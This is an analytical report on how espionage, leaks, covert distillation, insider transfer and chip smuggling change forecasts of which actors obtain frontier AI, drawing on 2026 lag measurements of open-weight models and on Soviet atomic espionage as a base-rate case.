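# How espionage, leaks, distillation and insiders change forecasts of who will have advanced AI

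## What a forecast of AI diffusion predicts, and the routes it can miss

AI diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first holder to others, by any route. A forecast of diffusion estimates which states, companies and groups will have systems of a given capability, and when. It usually starts from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The lag is the time between the first holder reaching a capability and a particular follower reaching it. Most forecasts are essentially claims about how long some lag will be, and governments rely on such claims when they decide how tightly to restrict exports of AI chips.

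Forecasts of how far followers will lag behind the leader usually assume that followers pay for their own progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing power and more efficient use of it. Training a model to a fixed level costs less each year, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect). The largest investor therefore reaches a new capability first, and smaller ones reach it as the price falls, by which time the largest investor has moved on. This account is reasonable if everyone trains their own models, but someone who copies a finished model gets the capability without waiting for the price to fall.

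### What there is to take

Current AI models are networks of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the model makes mistakes, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of acquiring the resources to develop a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing power but a good deal of human labour. Running the finished model (inference) requires additional chips for as long as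 anyone uses it.

A frontier model needs chips, data, algorithms and people. Algorithms are the easiest of these to underrate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI training or use more effective. An insight can be a new network design, a way of filtering data or a technique for serving answers at lower cost. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Insights are harder to guard than a model's weights, which sit on servers as a file, because they are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable are short enough to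 leak through an overheard phone call.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, without access to the stronger model's weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a model by the US company OpenAI, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. This kind of distillation can pass on selected skills, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do.

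### The routes, and which of them break the law

A follower can gain capability in at least ten ways. The first five rows below list ordinary routes. The rest list forms of illicit transfer, which in this report means moving models, know-how or controlled chips in violation of the law, a contract or the owner's terms of use.

| Route | What the follower gets | Standing under US law |
|---|---|---|
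| Own research | Techniques it finds for itself | Lawful |
| Publication | Insights in papers and technical reports | Lawful |
| Open release | Weights that a developer offers for download | Lawful within the licence |
| Hiring | Know-how in people's heads | Lawful, if they bring no trade secrets |
| Purchase | Chips, or paid access to a model | Lawful, unless the seller needs an export licence and has none |
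| Espionage | Weights, code or insights | Trade-secret theft, often with computer intrusion |
| Leak | Weights or insights that escape, on purpose or by accident | Varies: a deliberate leak can be trade-secret theft, a careless remark may only breach a contract |
| Insider transfer | Files or secrets from a member of staff | Trade-secret theft and breach of contract |
| Covert distillation | Outputs to train on | Breach of terms of use; deceptive access may also break computer-crime law |
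| Chip smuggling | Controlled chips | Breach of export law |

The categories overlap in some cases. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, which is both espionage and insider transfer. Hiring can also involve theft, when a new recruit brings the old employer's files. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors can bring such cases under the Economic Espionage Act, and the owner of the secrets can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

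Forecasts and news stories get the law wrong most often when they discuss distillation. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and it is common. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The main restrictions are contractual. OpenAI's *Education terms* forbid the use of output to develop competing models. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lets customers own what its Claude models produce, but bars them from using the service to train AI models without written permission. It is doubtful how far a court would enforce such clauses, since copyright probably covers neither weights nor outputs.

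Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers other legal claims against distillers. A trade-secret claim is weak because the distiller collects the kind of answer that any account holder could get. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, does not generally cover a plain breach of terms. It may cover people who use false accounts or borrowed credentials to get back in after the provider has cut them off. This matters because Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its models. The US government also distinguishes between acceptable and abusive distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, summarised in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, three security agencies accept distillation as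 a legitimate technique but accuse China-based companies of using it on an industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports one proposal before Congress that could change the law.

Export law is clearer for chips than for models. Under US rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a "release" of technology under these rules, but that letting them send prompts to the model probably is not. In May 2025, the Commerce Department rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for weights. The department can still demand a licence by writing to a single company, as it did on 12 June 2026, when it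 directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Four things "obtaining advanced AI" can mean

A forecast that a country will "obtain" a frontier model by 2028 could mean four things: the country will have a copy of the weights, run the model at scale for thousands or millions of tasks at once, be able to train an equally good model from scratch, or improve on the model. The forecast could be right in one of these senses and wrong in the other three.

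Suppose a thief sells the weights of a frontier model to two buyers. The figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The developer trained the model on 50,000 chips over three months, and running one copy takes 16 chips. The rich buyer owns 50,000 of the same chips and the poor buyer owns 160.

On the day of the sale both buyers have a copy, so a question about whether the weights would spread to two more holders resolves yes. The rich buyer can then run 3,125 copies at once and the poor buyer 10. Ten copies may be plenty for a small group that wants help with a cyberattack, but they would do very little for a national economy. The trend towards models that spend more computing power on each answer makes this worse for the poor buyer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that heavier reliance on inference raises the cost of each additional use. The poor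 buyer also could not easily grow by selling access. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that even a state thief such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices without comparable chips and economies of scale.

Reproduction is harder for both. The original training run used 150,000 chip-months (50,000 chips for three months). The rich buyer could repeat it in three months if it had the data, the training recipe and the engineers, but the stolen file supplies little of that, because weights reveal a model's architecture and, in Banerjee's judgement, not much else. The poor buyer would need about 78 years. If algorithms kept halving the requirement every eight months, and the poor buyer learned of every advance, it would wait a little over four years before a one-year run on its 160 chips was enough. This is the access effect, and a forecast without theft would give roughly the same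 answer for the poor buyer on all four meanings.

A stolen insight, by contrast, gives the recipient no model to run but can help them build better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a technique for training models on human feedback, which made chatbots much more usable. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards. An insight is worth little to a recipient without chips, data and engineers, except as something to sell.

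Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a company with few chips can keep up with the leaders: developing better algorithms and data, copying rivals' innovations, and training on rivals' outputs (distillation). Only its own algorithms and data can take it past the leaders, but copying and distillation help it catch up, which makes it easier to overtake them later. An innovation that helps the leaders just as much doesn't narrow the gap.

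Paid access fits none of the four meanings, though forecasts often fail to separate it from them. A customer who rents a model can use it at scale without holding a copy. After the Commerce Department's letter in June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every user, foreign or not. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 30 June, with access to Fable 5 due back the next day. Customers could use neither model for a couple of weeks, while a thief with the weights could have kept running them.

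A usable question therefore specifies the recipient, the capability, the date and what counts as having the capability. Evidence can settle "Will any company based in China be able, by the end of 2027, to train from scratch a model as good as the best of December 2026?", but not "Will China get frontier AI?", which omits the date and leaves the other three vague.

### Rates, and three errors

Three more terms help quantify the routes. A base rate is how often an event happened in a defined set of comparable past cases. If spies obtained the central design in three of ten comparable weapons programmes, the base rate is 30 per cent. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. For example, a 10 per cent yearly hazard of theft gives a 27 per cent chance of at least one theft within three years, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Absorption is a recipient's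 ability to turn what it obtained into a working capability. A company that steals a training recipe has little absorption if it employs nobody who can keep ten thousand chips working together.

One error that the rest of this report examines is leaving out illicit routes. A forecast built only on training budgets gives an actor with 160 chips no chance of holding a frontier model next year, and a single theft would prove it wrong. Leaving out these routes can also make a forecast overestimate a follower's progress. If the follower has been keeping up partly by distillation and developers learn to block it, the follower will slow down in a way that a forecast based on its budget would miss.

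Forecasters who account for the illicit routes tend to count them twice. Suppose a follower trails by eight months and would trail by ten without distillation. A forecaster who starts from the observed eight months and subtracts two for distillation gets six, which is wrong because the eight months already include its effect. Only a change in how much distillation happens, or in how well it works, justifies an adjustment. This is true however much distillation contributes, which is disputed. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

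The remaining error is to treat a sudden jump as a smooth trend. Suppose the lag is twelve months, with a 10 per cent chance that someone steals the weights this year and can run them at once. A forecaster might well report the weighted average, 10.8 months, but the actual lag will be either twelve months or zero, and a government that plans for 10.8 has prepared for neither. The jump also may not last. If the thief can run the model but not improve on it, the lag starts to grow again as soon as the original developer finishes a better one.

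## Measuring how far behind followers are, and what the lag already contains

To measure a lag, a forecaster picks a test or capability index, finds the dates when the leader and the follower first reached a given score, and calculates the time between them. Every step involves choices, and in 2026, published lags for leading Chinese models ranged from about two to eight months.

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models, whose developers offer the weights for download, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly measures how far China trails the United States. The gap is also the furthest behind that anyone with enough chips can be, since they can always download the best open-weight model.

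### The newest measurements

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching or beating an open-weight model's score and the release of the open-weight model's weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

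The 64-day figure is a lag in the strict sense, the time between the leader and a follower reaching the same level. The 93-day figure is how long ago the level that open-weight models have now reached was first achieved, and it rises by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. If a follower released a model every four months, each two months behind the leader, its gap measured this second way would range from two to six months and average four.

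The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. This standard is generous to open-weight models, because they only have to come out ahead in 5 per cent of the recalculations that Epoch ran on resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap rose to six months.

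Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities specifically. That model, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then, the best closed model scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

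The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same two models on a wider range of tasks.

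| Measurement | Follower | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | General index | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter standard |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; simulated network attacks | 4 months; just under 7 months |
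| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General tests; cyber tests | 6 months; 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General tests | 8 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the variation in estimates of the lag comes from the task tested. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall. AISI found it level with a model five months older on 70 short exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. But it did worse than a model seven months older at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 also did worse on the network than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model can stall either because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. Still, a forecaster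 worried about autonomous attacks should start from the longer lag on the network test.

AISI gave every model the same allowance of text to read and write, but the models differ in price. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with the older Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford more attempts with the open-weight models, which might narrow the gap.

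Average scores can also make a lag look short when the follower cannot yet do what matters most. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test in July of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. On the simulated network, Kimi K3's average attempt got as far as step 17, while the top US models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 flaws in a browser engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

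Two months later, an open-weight model had passed a similar threshold. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months before. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview fit their account fairly well. On this evidence, the question "Can an open-weight model build complete exploits?" resolves yes, but "Is an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview?" resolves no.

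Much of GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months comes from the choice of dates. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, GPT-5.4 was a little over five months old and GPT-5.5 a little under four. The rest of the lag built up between August and Epoch's report in mid-October. The follower's date is also debatable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, so the lag would have been different for a customer of Z.ai than for someone who needed the weights.

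Another drawback of looking back from the follower's score is that it dates a level the follower has already reached, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know when the follower will reach the leader's current level. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, which compares models on the benchmarks of their own era, says open-weight models matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. Seven months was the more useful figure for someone asking how long followers would take to match the best model of the day.

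The lag also depends on who is following. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That is the relevant lag for a small group with no data centre, and it is much longer than the lag for a Chinese laboratory.

### What public scores miss

Developers can train towards a public benchmark, deliberately or by tuning their models until the published scores improve, but they cannot easily do so when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and puts open-weight models eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. Epoch AI warns that its own average may understate the gap for this reason. Its staff also gave six models 11 tasks from their daily work, and the open-weight models struggled even with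 well-defined ones. Forecasters who want to predict what followers will be able to do in practice should probably add a few months to a lag drawn from public scores. AISI's tests may slightly overstate the gap, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

Release dates give the wrong lag when the leader and the follower hold models back for different lengths of time. Suppose the leader keeps a model inside its laboratory for *a* months before release and the follower keeps its equivalent for *b* months. If the release dates are *L* months apart, the true lag is *L* + *a* − *b*. With *L* = 3, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the follower is five months behind. Few outsiders know *a* or *b*, although some delays are public. Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model 13 days before everyone else, and Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders.

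The date from which to measure the lag depends on how the follower gets the capability. A company cannot distil a model until it can query it, so a forecast of distillation should count from the release date (or the date of limited access). A thief can take weights before release, so a forecast of theft should count from the day the model exists inside the laboratory. The thief could then have a capability before the leader's paying customers do.

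Followers also borrow from one another. Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Amazon could download Kimi like anyone else. Ergo's 177-day lag is therefore some evidence of how well Amazon can train a model, but not of the best model it can run. A company that adapts another developer's open-weight model also has a short measured lag, and may be unable to repeat the result if the releases stop. That is conceivable, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer before deciding against it. Measured lags are a poor guide to how many organisations could keep up on their own, because one developer that releases its weights can shorten the lag of dozens of others.

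### Illicit transfer is already in the observed lag

If a follower trails by 7 months and covert distillation saves it *d* months, it would trail by 7 + *d* without the distillation. Estimates of *d* vary widely, but the arithmetic is the same for any value:

| What the forecaster expects | Lag to use | If *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Covert distillation continues as before | 7 | 7 months |
| A crackdown stops it completely | 7 + *d* | 10 months |
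| A crackdown removes a third of the benefit | 7 + *d*/3 | 8 months |
| Distillation improves and saves one more month | 7 − 1 | 6 months |

The observed lag of 7 months already reflects distillation, so subtracting *d* from it would count the saving twice, unless the saving were about to double. Subtraction is correct if the starting number leaves out distillation. For example, a model of training costs might predict that a follower with a certain budget, working alone, would trail by 10 months. Subtracting 3 months for distillation then gives 7, which should match the observed lag.

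Modellers can make the same mistake when they estimate how much computing power a follower needs. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored almost as high (148 against 150). If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, six months account for a factor of about 1.7. Good engineering, benchmark-targeted training, distillation and errors in the estimates may each explain part of the remaining factor of seven. A modeller who attributes all of it to Moonshot's own efficiency has already counted any gain from distillation and should not subtract that gain again.

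A crackdown would take time to affect the lag. Followers would keep the models they have already trained, and the lag can grow by at most one month per month, which happens only if the follower stops improving. If the follower continued at three-quarters of the leader's pace, the lag would grow by a quarter of a month each month and take a year to go from 7 months to 10. After three months it would be 7.75 months, an increase too small for the measurements above to detect, so a government that checked then might wrongly conclude that the crackdown had failed.

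The same argument applies to other routes that have been running steadily, including chip smuggling and the hiring of staff who bring secrets with them. The time saved by each route can't necessarily be added together. A company may need smuggled chips to train on distilled data, for example, so blocking either route might remove part of the benefit of both. If a rare event such as the theft of a frontier model's weights didn't happen during the measurement period, the 7-month lag includes no saving from it, and the forecaster should account separately for the chance of one. If a theft did occur and stayed secret, the lag may already include its effect.

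### Forecasts that leave theft out

Some forecasts extrapolate the observed gap without accounting for its causes. In *Prediction*, Dborin charted how far open-weight models trailed on an Artificial Analysis index and forecast that a frontier open-source model would arrive on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on that day.

Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in a similar way. They use data from the evaluation organisation METR on the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind, with task lengths doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But this extrapolation assumes the rates will hold. If distillation is part of the reason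 open-weight models are improving so fast, they may slow down as they approach the leader, because there will be less left to copy.

Other forecasts start from resources. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* models how falling costs bring a capability within reach of more actors. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that only a handful of states have the money, computing power and talent to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They cite estimates that training a leading model becomes two to three and a half times as expensive every year, and that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. Theft would barely change their conclusion about training, but it could matter a great deal for what they call sovereignty at the level of inference, the ability to run a capable model on one's own machines.

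Adding theft to a resource-based forecast changes it most for actors who are far behind. Suppose a group needs four years before it can afford to train a model as good as today's best, and has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting stolen weights that it can run. Its chance of having such a model before the four years are up is zero in a forecast without theft and 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴) in one with it. For a laboratory that has the same annual chance of getting stolen weights but will match the model by itself in seven months, the chance of getting them before then is only about 6 per cent.

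A few models do include theft, among them the security forecast that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models whether a laboratory should release a dangerous AI system or restrict it. Each actor has several routes to an adequate substitute: its own development, theft, leaks, distillation, access through intermediaries and other developers' releases. Every route has a constant hazard rate, and the actor gets the capability through whichever route succeeds first. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers have a combined rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait 1/0.95 years on average, or about 13 months. Defenders scattered across many organisations have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. Restriction then gives the attackers a head start, although Commey stresses that release can still be worse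 because it also gives opportunists the capability.

Double-counting is also a problem with these rates. Suppose illicit routes make up 0.20 of the attackers' rate of 0.95. Blocking them would lower the rate to 0.75 and lengthen the average wait to 16 months. A forecaster who took 0.95 from observed behaviour and then added 0.20 for theft would get a rate of 1.15 and a wait of about 10 months, which is too short.

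The constant rates suit theft better than research. An actor that has spent a year developing its own model is normally closer to finishing than it was on the first day, but a constant hazard rate leaves out that progress. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one event can supply many actors at once. If a thief posts a model's weights online, every attacker and defender with enough chips can have the model the same day.

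## Estimating from atomic espionage: how many spies, and how much time they saved

A hazard rate for theft has to come from past cases. The best documented is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Historians can now name at least seven people who spied on the project from inside. But estimates of the share of staff who were spies vary more than a thousandfold depending on who is counted, and estimates of the time they saved the Soviet Union range from none to about three years.

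### What the spies passed on

An atomic bomb needs fissile material and a design that brings the material together fast enough to explode. The material is either uranium-235, which huge plants separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State and designed its bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. In the plutonium bomb, explosives crushed a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction took off, a method called implosion. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of this design.

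Two Soviet services sought atomic secrets, the GRU (military intelligence) and the agency later called the KGB. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian describes 1941 to 1943 as barren years for the KGB in the American atomic project. The KGB gained most of its known sources in the project in 1944, partly by luck. The army drafted a communist machinist, David Greenglass, and happened to post him to Los Alamos. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a Soviet spy ring.

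| Spy | Position | What they passed on | First publicly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Reactor data and a tiny sample of uranium-235 | 1946 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist, New York and then Los Alamos | Research on enriching uranium; a sketch of the implosion bomb with its dimensions | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and a piece of the trigger | 1950 |
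| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | The implosion design; methods of separating uranium | 1995 |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer for a contractor, New York | Plans of the Oak Ridge enrichment plant | 2009 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Unknown; he worked on detonating circuits | 2019 |

At least two more people in the project worked for the GRU. Clarence Hiskey was a chemist in New York and Chicago, and George Koval, an American with a Moscow engineering degree, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and in Ohio.

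Fuchs did far more damage than most of the others. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, points out that Fuchs understood both the bomb's design and how its material was produced, which hardly any other senior researcher did. Seborer would have known his own group's electronics but nothing about making plutonium. Carr found no evidence in the laboratory's records for the *New York Times*' 2020 report that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. The number of spies is therefore a poor guide to how much leaked. McNutt could have seen more, but he had money in a summer resort in upstate New York and annoyed the KGB by refusing to move to Oak Ridge.

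### How common spies were

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, calculated the project's staff size from a once-secret personnel report. The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. Turnover was so high that about 485,000 people had worked on it by the end of the war, and hires reached roughly 610,000 by the end of 1946.

The staff of Los Alamos is harder to count. By Wellerstein's figures, it had a couple of thousand contractor employees at most, but that leaves out soldiers, including Greenglass and Seborer. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos had more than 1,800 army technical staff by September 1945, and 42 per cent of the laboratory's workforce wore army uniform at the height of the war effort. If those two figures cover the same soldiers at about the same time, the laboratory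 had around 4,300 people.

One estimate of how many people understood the whole weapon comes from Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He said only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Wanganui Chronicle, 1950).

| Whom to count | People | Known spies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired by the end of 1946 | 610,000 | 7 | 1 in 87,000 |
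| Everyone employed during the war | 485,000 | 7 | 1 in 69,000 |
| Staff at the 1944 peak | 125,310 | 7 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Los Alamos, 1945 | About 4,300 | 4 | 1 in 1,100 |
| People who could make the bomb | About 150 | 1 or 2 | 1 in 150 or 1 in 75 |

Nunn May is missing from these counts because he worked in Canada. The bottom row is rough because Dean's figure is for 1950 and because Hall may not have belonged in the group, though Fuchs certainly did.

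If each person at another secret laboratory with 2,000 staff independently has a chance *p* of being a spy, the chance that the laboratory employs at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This gives 3 per cent using the rate for everyone the project employed during the war, and 84 per cent using the Los Alamos rate. The Los Alamos rate is the better choice, since a large part of the project's staff were construction workers with no access to valuable secrets. But 84 per cent is probably too high, because spies do not turn up independently. Rosenberg recruited both McNutt and Greenglass, and Greenglass's wife helped recruit him. If spies cluster, more laboratories will have none for the same average rate.

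### A count that grew for seventy years

Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that the project's security officers listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. Anyone counting the laboratory's spies in August 1945 would have found none.

Counterintelligence did better at other sites. FBI agents following a GRU officer saw him meet Hiskey, and the army called Hiskey up from the reserves and posted him to rural Canada. A bug in a Communist organiser's house recorded a Berkeley physicist, Joseph Weinberg, offering to help the Soviet Union. Weinberg lost his place on the project. So did the chemist Martin Kamen after a lunch with a KGB officer, although Kamen may have given nothing away. Counterintelligence officers would rather remove a suspect at once than wait for enough evidence to prosecute, Haynes explains, so a base rate calculated from convictions misses people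 like Hiskey.

Investigators first identified spies at Los Alamos through Venona, an American project to decode Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. The cables pointed to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His description of his courier led the FBI to Harry Gold, who led it to Greenglass. Gold knew both men only because the KGB, short of couriers, had ignored its own good practice and sent him to meet two spies at the same site. Without that mistake, Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, there would have been no Rosenberg case. Hall had a different courier and did not confess, and the government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables. The public learned about him in 1995, when the government released the decoded messages.

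Oscar Seborer took longer still. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that an FBI informant inside the American Communist Party began reporting on the Seborer brothers in late 1954, and that by the end of 1955 the FBI had been told that Oscar had handed over the formula for the bomb. The FBI could not investigate openly without exposing the informant, and Seborer was already out of its reach in East Germany. Klehr and Haynes used FBI files released decades later, and a former KGB officer's notes on Soviet archives that became public in 2009, to identify him in 2019, four years after his death.

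The public count of spies at Los Alamos was two in 1950, three in 1995 and four in 2019. The FBI had all four names by the mid-1950s, so for about forty years the public count was half the government's. The government's own count was also too low in 1950, because it had not yet heard of Seborer.

A forecaster who has only a recent count of spies or thefts should treat it as a minimum. Doubling a count made five years after the event would have been about right for Los Alamos, though one case can't establish a general correction. The current count of four Los Alamos spies may also be too low, because some cover names in the Venona cables still haven't been matched to real people and very little from the GRU's files has become public.

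Late revelations can also inflate a count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) repeated a claim from KGB sources that ten agents of similar calibre to Fuchs had worked in the West, and discussed the motives of one of them, an American physicist called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes conclude that Russian intelligence invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been exposed.

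### How much time the spies saved

Dean, a well-placed official, thought Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, because Fuchs "knew all about it". He made this estimate nine months after Fuchs's arrest, when nobody outside the Soviet Union knew much about the Soviet programme.

David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, had much better evidence, including Soviet archives and interviews with people who had worked on the bomb. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb. It tested one on 29 August 1949, so espionage would have saved between 16 and 40 months. Holloway based his conclusion mainly on the strength of Soviet physics. By 1941 Soviet researchers had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for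 a chain reaction, and they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently, although Fuchs had passed on some early American work on that too.

Other writers give similar figures. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, says the spies saved a year or two, and cites Holloway's book. The Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates". Neither made a separate calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

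A stolen design saves time only if design work is what is holding the programme up. Suppose a country needs 48 months to make its plutonium and 36 months to design a bomb, and does both at once. Stealing the design saves no time, because the plutonium still takes 48 months. If the design would have taken 60 months, stealing it saves 12.

A shortage of fissile material seriously constrained the Soviet Union. Wellerstein notes that producing this material is most of the work of making a nuclear weapon, and that the Soviets had to work out most of the processes themselves. Their ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the United States had a near-monopoly on ore with 50 per cent or more. This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates of how much time espionage saved.

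But the stolen design also helped with the shortage of material. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, and the historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that enriching enough uranium for one would have been slower and more expensive for the Soviets than making plutonium. Plutonium doesn't work in that design and needs implosion, which Fuchs and Hall had described, so their reports made the easier material usable.

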